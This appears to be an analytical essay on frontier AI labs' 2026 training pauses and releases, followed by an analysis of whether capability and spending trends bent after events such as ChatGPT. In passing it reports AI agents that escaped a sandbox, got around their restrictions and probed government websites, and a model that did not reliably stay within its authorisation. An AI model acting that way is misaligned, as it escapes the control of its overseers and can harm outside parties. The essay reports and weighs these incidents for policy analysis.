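Anthropic had loosened its rules five months earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles growing risks, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

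By June Anthropic was talking about slowing down again. Its co-founder Jack Clark and the researcher Marina Favaro wrote that it would be "good for the world" to have the option of slowing or pausing, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* scorns this offer because it applied only if every rival slowed down too. That month Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that political institutions were moving far too slowly to keep up with AI.

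Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already proposed a body to set standards and test the most capable models. The Economist reported his plan on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The break-ins therefore did not give the laboratories the idea of slowing down. But an essay in favour of having the option to pause is not much of a plan, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly scheduled a pause in training before July.

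### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

| Made public | Laboratory | Measure | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Halted outside hacking evaluations and paused riskier training environments | Several weeks |
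| By 25 September | OpenAI | Paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No end date set |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Began a trial wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

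In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) links the August pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. But OpenAI had also said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. The extra controls for such a model might have delayed training even without any break-ins. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pause.

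The September pause is more clearly connected to an incident. OpenAI stopped the affected training run after the agent got around its restrictions on 20 September, and announced the wider pause within five days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives the same cause, although the Associated Press connected the pause to the probing of government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and later described a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

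GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case of a laboratory giving up a product. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The agents at Hugging Face had failed in much the same way. Before July, OpenAI might have treated such a failure as something to fix after launch.

Anthropic changed its staffing as well as its schedule. By the end of November, it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running finished models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also began requiring its most sensitive models to run only on computers that few employees can access. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training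 a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, postponed full internal use of one frontier model and suspended general release of new ones.

### "Not due to any safety or security incidents"

Amodei denied fairly directly that the break-ins caused Anthropic's pretraining delay, the longest pause with a stated minimum. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing, "This delay was not due to any safety or security incidents". He added that there had been no credible concern about such an incident either, and that Anthropic had acted to hold itself to a higher standard.

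There are good reasons to believe him about the immediate cause. Anthropic had said in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay a pretraining run by more than a month. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise hostile to the company, points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic said it delayed the run to protect the model's parameters from theft, which was not the problem at Hugging Face.

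The denial doesn't rule out an indirect effect. In September Amodei had cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. A company that followed this advice would raise its standards without waiting for an incident of its own, and its chief executive could then truthfully say that no incident had caused the delay. One of the delay's two main purposes was to improve alignment, meaning how closely the model behaves as its developers intend, and the break-ins had exposed weaknesses in alignment.

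Amodei's other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement). He said progress sped up in roughly the same summer, so we can't separate the two influences by their timing. The break-ins probably made the delay easier to justify to staff and investors, but Anthropic might have delayed the run without them.

### How much progress is six weeks?

Capability has recently risen by about 15 points a year on one widely used index. At that rate, six weeks is worth

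15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points,

provided that the delay passes through in full, so that every later model arrives six weeks late. Even then, the delay would only shift the curve, so the loss would never grow.

The six-week delay will probably set progress back by less than six weeks because Anthropic did not stop its research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller experiments are continuing and will make up for part of the delay, though far from all of it. Researchers use such experiments to choose data and training methods before they commit to an expensive run. If they find improvements during the extra six weeks, the run starts later but produces a better model. If half of the expected 1.7 points would have come from this kind of work, the delay would reduce progress by about 0.9 points.

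Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a far lower estimate. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where he works, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. At 15 points a year, three days of progress is about a tenth of a point. The estimate depends on the project's assumptions about how much AI research will speed itself up, so it is stronger evidence for a small effect than for the exact figure.

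Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait to have a larger effect than a one-off delay if the company keeps it up. The wait would apply to every generation of models, adding up to six weeks after three generations. If a new generation took 120 days and the wait added its full length, each cycle would take 134 days, about 12 per cent longer, so development would continue at a slower pace rather than being pushed back once. In the project's model, keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay it by about two months. Lifland stresses that these figures are highly uncertain.

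A rival's progress can also offset a delay. For example, suppose the leading laboratory stands at 100, a rival stands at 99, and both gain 15 points a year. If the leader stops for six weeks, it stays at 100 while the rival reaches 100.7. Without the stop, the best model would have reached 101.7, so the frontier loses only 1 point, the size of the original gap. If the rival were three months behind instead, it would still trail the leader after six weeks, and the frontier would lose 1.7 points.

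Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right about the effect on Anthropic's position in the race, but the closer the rivals are, the less a delay at one company slows the whole field.

### What the other companies did

Google kept releasing models. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the development Amodei most wanted to slow.

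Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together, but he said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" in response to Amodei's September essay.

Microsoft and Amazon had said before the break-ins that they were content to let others lead at the frontier, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). He attributes this largely to customers' complaints about cost, and both companies have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Their position is therefore not evidence that the break-ins caused a slowdown.

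In August Siegler compared the mood at the frontier laboratories to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake. He noted that the comparison is imperfect because the laboratories had no formal agreement. Without one, Google was free in the autumn to overtake two leading companies that had slowed parts of their work.

### From a letter to an accord

By mid-August some employees of the leading laboratories were publicly calling for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development. Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman said he agreed about the pace and promised that OpenAI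 would match that commitment.

Politicians in Washington were less enthusiastic. The next day the Speaker of the House warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (Digital Journal, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). President Trump was also sceptical. Yet on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It also doesn't require anyone to slow down, so Google didn't breach it by releasing four models in the following weeks.

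Two further proposals appeared on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He asked Congress for a law with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start training or internally using a frontier model, as well as before selling it.
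- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and officials could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days.
- Officials could stop the training or use of models above certain capability levels if safety had not kept up.

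OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

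(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. The result depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens, so regulators would have to standardize both before comparing companies.

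UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan is stronger on this point, but it gives officials wide discretion. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei proposed no check on those officials and that established companies would write the rules. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, which answers part of the complaint. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of sight, whereas this debate is public. That defence is only partly convincing, because a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it.

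None of these proposals had become federal law by early December. Lotz observes that the states have led so far, but the break-ins did not prompt California's or New York's law on frontier AI. California passed its law in 2025, and New York settled the terms of its own by April 2026, though it does not take effect until January 2027. The break-ins may have more influence on the next Congress, since Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

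### A new direction or a few weeks' pause?

Anthropic's change of position is the best evidence of a deeper shift. In February it said it would not pause without a significant lead. In November it delayed its next model although, by Amodei's account, its American rivals were rarely more than a few months away. OpenAI dropped a planned release, and both companies said publicly that they had given something up by being cautious. Now that two of the leading laboratories have done this within four months, staff and customers may come to expect it, and a company that later ignored a similar warning would find that harder to justify.

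A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that the position makes sense for a company that worries about both AI and its rivals. Suppose the company thinks a fast race has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it leads, but only a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, but the company could still favour slowing everyone down and accept short delays in the meantime. On this view, Anthropic's restraint would be sincere, but its competitors would always limit it.

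One argument that the laboratories only paused is that they kept releasing products. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its August announcement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches argues that the products that bring in money arrived on schedule, while Anthropic held back a training run that outsiders can't see and the general release of some newer models. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for the training run, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Another of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one pretraining run and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

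The prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, but it doesn't show how much the delay set the company back. Outside evaluators could help determine this if they can see the training schedule. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. But thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. He doubts that mandatory tests and audits will achieve much unless someone can act on the results.

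Some of these measures are more likely to persist than others. Anthropic is unlikely to undo 18,000 security repairs, and moving more than 100 people back to their old teams would take effort. The waiting period is easier to drop. Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and Anthropic abandoned a firmer pledge in February. Competition would be the most likely reason to abandon these too, and only a law or an enforceable agreement would also bind its rivals.

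So far the evidence fits a pause of weeks better than a new direction for the industry, although the changes to safety work inside the two companies will probably last longer. Anthropic faces the next decision in January. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if its safeguards are still not good enough, but a second delay would be harder to explain to shareholders if Google's models keep improving.

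## Do capability and spending trends bend when a demonstration happens?

A six-week delay at one laboratory would be hard to find in the data on AI progress, because it amounts to less than two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the margin of error for a single leading model is often two or three points either way. The effects people credit to ChatGPT should be easier to find, because they are supposed to be much larger and have had four years to build up. Four data series cover enough of the period to test for a break in the trend.

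| Series | Earlier growth | Later growth | Where the slope changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (combined benchmark score) | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon (length of task AI can complete) | Doubles every 196 days, 2019–2025 | Doubles every 89 days since 2024 | October 2024, by Epoch's estimate |
| Training compute of the largest models | About fivefold a year since 2020 | About the same | No clear change |
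| Capital spending of four large technology companies | About 26% a year, 2020–2022 | About 70% a year, 2023–2026 | 2024 |

The research institute Epoch AI builds its index from dozens of benchmarks. It uses the results of models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each one is, then gives every model a single score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

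METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The growth rates in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Globaia, which publishes charts of global trends, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. It puts the longest horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

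### How Epoch dated the change

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best available score grew 1.85 times as fast after 8 April 2024 as before. The analysis covers the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The researchers tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend, fitted two straight lines that met at each date, and chose the date with the smallest errors.

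The date is much less certain than it sounds. When Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeated the analysis on resampled data, the middle 90 per cent of dates ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The speed-up itself ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. In 80 to 90 per cent of the samples, depending on the measure of fit, two lines fitted better than one. The paper did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, though it acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous.

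The index's scale also matters. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. If index points above 130 are easier to gain than those below, the index would bend upwards even if progress were steady. METR's horizon is a partial check because it measures tasks in hours. Epoch found that the horizon's growth also sped up, by about 40 per cent in October 2024.

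### ChatGPT or reasoning models?

The best estimate for the date of the bend is 16 months after ChatGPT's release and five months before that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first released reasoning model. Both releases fall outside the 90 per cent range, which begins 15 weeks after ChatGPT came out and ends 24 days before o1-preview did.

Epoch AI's method probably made the bend look earlier than it was, because its two lines had to meet and so could not show a sudden jump. In April 2026, Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results. For three of four measures, a pair of separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

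Epoch AI later updated the lines with data to September 2026. Scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace. Extended backward, the lines meet in early February 2024. A method that allows no jump would therefore date the change months too early, even if reasoning models caused all of it.

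DeepSeek's models help separate the effect of method from that of spending, because the company built R1 by training V3 further. Epoch estimates that this took about 18 per cent more compute and raised the score from 133.1 to 139.7. Compute that grows fivefold a year rises 18 per cent in about five weeks, but the 6.6-point gain equals about a year's progress for models without reasoning. The gain did not require a much larger training budget, though R1 uses more compute each time it answers.

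OpenAI had worked on training models to reason before it released ChatGPT. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained one model to write out solutions to school maths problems and another to judge which were correct. By the prior-plans test, ChatGPT did not give OpenAI the idea, though its success may have helped pay for later work.

### Could the money have taken 16 months?

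If money caused the bend, we would expect it to come long after ChatGPT's release. Suppose a company decided in February 2023 to buy more chips. If delivery took nine months, installation two, training three and testing two, its new model would appear in June 2024, well inside Epoch's range.

Chip sales did rise within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was between $3.6 billion and $3.9 billion in every quarter of the year to January 2023, then reached $4.3 billion in the next quarter and $10.3 billion in the quarter to July 2023. Some of the increase would have come anyway, because Nvidia had recently begun selling a much better chip, the H100, but few data series in AI show such a sharp break so soon after a demonstration.

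Scores for models without reasoning also began to rise faster. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best such model almost a year later, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5. By February 2025 GPT-4.5 had reached 137.6, a gain of 11 points in a year. Epoch fits a single straight line to these models, which hides the change. Newly bought chips are a plausible explanation, and the speedup is the best evidence in the index for an effect of ChatGPT. But the first year was slow partly because GPT-4 was so far ahead. OpenAI had finished training it before ChatGPT existed, and rivals needed a year to catch up.

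Total capital spending fits the money explanation less well. The table compares the combined spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reported with what they would have spent if spending had kept growing as it did from 2020 to 2022.

| Year | Actual, $ billion | At 26% a year from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 95 | – |
| 2021 | 130 | – |
| 2022 | 150 | 150 |
| 2023 | 150 | 190 |
| 2024 | 230 | 240 |
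| 2025 | 410 | 300 |
| 2026 (planned) | 725 | 380 |

The last two actual figures come from a Financial Times count, reported by Tom's Hardware in 2026, that seems to include more leased equipment than the earlier figures do. Spending was below its old trend in 2023 and did not rise above it until 2025. Amazon's heavy warehouse building during the pandemic raised the old trend, which made it harder to exceed. Even so, money that these companies spent in 2025 can't explain a bend in 2024. The companies could have caused that bend only by moving existing budgets towards AI, and Nvidia's sales suggest that some of them did.

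Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, or about 55 per cent growth a year. That matched Epoch's earlier projection, so spending has recently followed a steady curve, with no obvious further break at DeepSeek R1 or any other single event.

#### A trend that needed help to stay straight

If new money had sped up AI by paying for larger training runs, training compute should have started to grow faster. It has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Globaia, with no visible break after ChatGPT. But outsiders can only estimate the compute of most recent models, because the companies stopped publishing it.

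A steady trend can also hide an effect. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has risen about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a run costing $50 million would be followed three years later by one costing about $690 million, which somebody has to agree to fund. If investors would have refused without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT kept compute growth from slowing. A trend-break test would find nothing, even though ChatGPT had a large effect.

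### What would settle it

The most helpful evidence would be the laboratories' private records of when chips were delivered and how much compute each model used. If these showed that the best models of mid-2024 were trained on chips ordered after ChatGPT's release, the case for money as the explanation would be much stronger. A laboratory could also retrain an early 2024 model with later methods but the same amount of compute. The difference in scores between the two versions would show how much of the improvement can't be explained by money for larger runs.

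Results from different kinds of task provide some evidence that reasoning models explain more of the acceleration than spending does. More compute should improve most abilities, while reinforcement learning, which is used to train reasoning models, works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. The three Epoch measures that accelerated all concentrate on those two fields. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. However, Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a modest change.

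The two causes are also connected. Researchers needed chips to experiment with reasoning, and investors impressed by ChatGPT provided part of the money for them. Even perfect records of chip deliveries would not show how many of these experiments OpenAI would have run on a smaller budget.

### A second bend, inside Anthropic

Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again in October 2025, although most of the evidence is private. METR's staff worked inside the company for 11 weeks in 2026. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Globaia reads METR's chart as showing growth rising from about 15 to 29 points a year.

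METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It roughly guessed that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from using AI to develop AI. That explanation does not require a famous demonstration. The estimate also includes several models that Anthropic had not released, so a capability trend can evidently bend while outsiders see very little.

There are several reasons for doubt. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case Anthropic has partly been catching up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration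 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in pace, though he concedes that the public models alone could be read that way. Benjamin Todd, writing in 2026 with less data, suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one strong result might reflect an unusually large increase in compute that a company couldn't keep repeating.

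Another step may have followed in November 2026. Globaia puts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 174 on the Epoch index. Epoch's reasoning line, fitted before September, predicted about 168 for November, with 174 at the upper edge of its 90 per cent range. Epoch recalculates old scores whenever it adds models, so the two figures may not be quite comparable. If the score holds up, the step came during the autumn's pauses, but Anthropic would have done most of the work earlier.

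### Too many demonstrations

Epoch's best estimate for the date of the 2024 bend is one day before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4 Turbo that set a new record on the index. Almost nobody thinks that update changed the course of AI. The two dates are close because record-setting releases have become so common that almost any date falls near one.

Since February 2024, a new model has taken the lead on the index 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If these record-setting releases came exactly seven weeks apart, no date would be more than three and a half weeks from one, and a date picked at random would have a 57 per cent chance of falling within two weeks of one. Real releases are less regular, so some gaps are longer, but there are also many events that set no record, such as new products, contests and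 disclosed incidents.

A researcher who chooses one event in advance still can't rule out the others as explanations for the bend, because its date has a margin of error of 17 months and several events will fit equally well.

### How soon the next company arrives

The same seven weeks can be used to estimate how far behind the runner-up was. If a laboratory had kept its record-setting model private, another public model would typically have passed it within two months. But companies often beat their own records, so this estimate makes the runner-up look closer than it was. Epoch's scores show how long a different company took to catch up in six cases.

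| Record-setting model | First match from another company | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 50 weeks |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 19 weeks |
| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 7 weeks |

The scores are too imprecise to give exact gaps, but no gap after GPT-4's is longer than about four months. A demonstration in 2023 could therefore bring forward the date when the public notices a level of capability by much more than one in 2026 could. The leader may also have shortened these gaps, since rivals can learn from its model or hurry a release in response.

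The June issue of *The Epoch Brief* reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. In July, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached a level that OpenAI had passed in March. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. The public might have waited somewhat longer than this for the same capabilities if American companies had shown nothing, because Chinese laboratories study American releases closely.

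### Sudden jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. Its researchers measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention put it 30 units above the expected level, that was a 15-year jump. They recorded jumps of at least ten years and treated those above 100 years as large.

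*Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, lists ten events that clearly produced a large jump in at least one trend, and AI Impacts found 53 others whose jumps were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb, which put the energy released per kilogram of explosive thousands of years ahead of its trend. The researchers chose trends where they expected jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

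AI's famous events look small on this scale. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, or in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. By the same method, the first reasoning models were about nine months ahead of the older trend on Epoch's index, and Fable 5.2, if its score is right, was about five months ahead of the newer trend.

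This makes it less likely that a celebrated AI system was far beyond anything its rivals could soon have built, but it is weak evidence about how a demonstration affects the people who see it. ChatGPT changed what several companies did next, even though it was hardly better than models OpenAI already sold to programmers, and AI Impacts' method would therefore show almost no jump.

### Studies with a comparison group

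A few researchers have measured the effects of a release by comparing people who could use the product with people who could not. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, compares Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other questions, with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to the other sites.

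David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 by following more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, perhaps because they found ways around the ban.

Both studies measure how people used a product, and neither shows whether AI developed faster. To find that out, researchers would need to compare frontier laboratories with one whose staff didn't know about ChatGPT, and no such laboratory exists.

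Software security offers a better test, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some organisations and withheld it from others. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. That total doesn't separate the effect of the model itself from that of alarmed companies searching harder with other tools. Comparing organisations that had access in April with similar ones that gained it in June would begin to separate the two.
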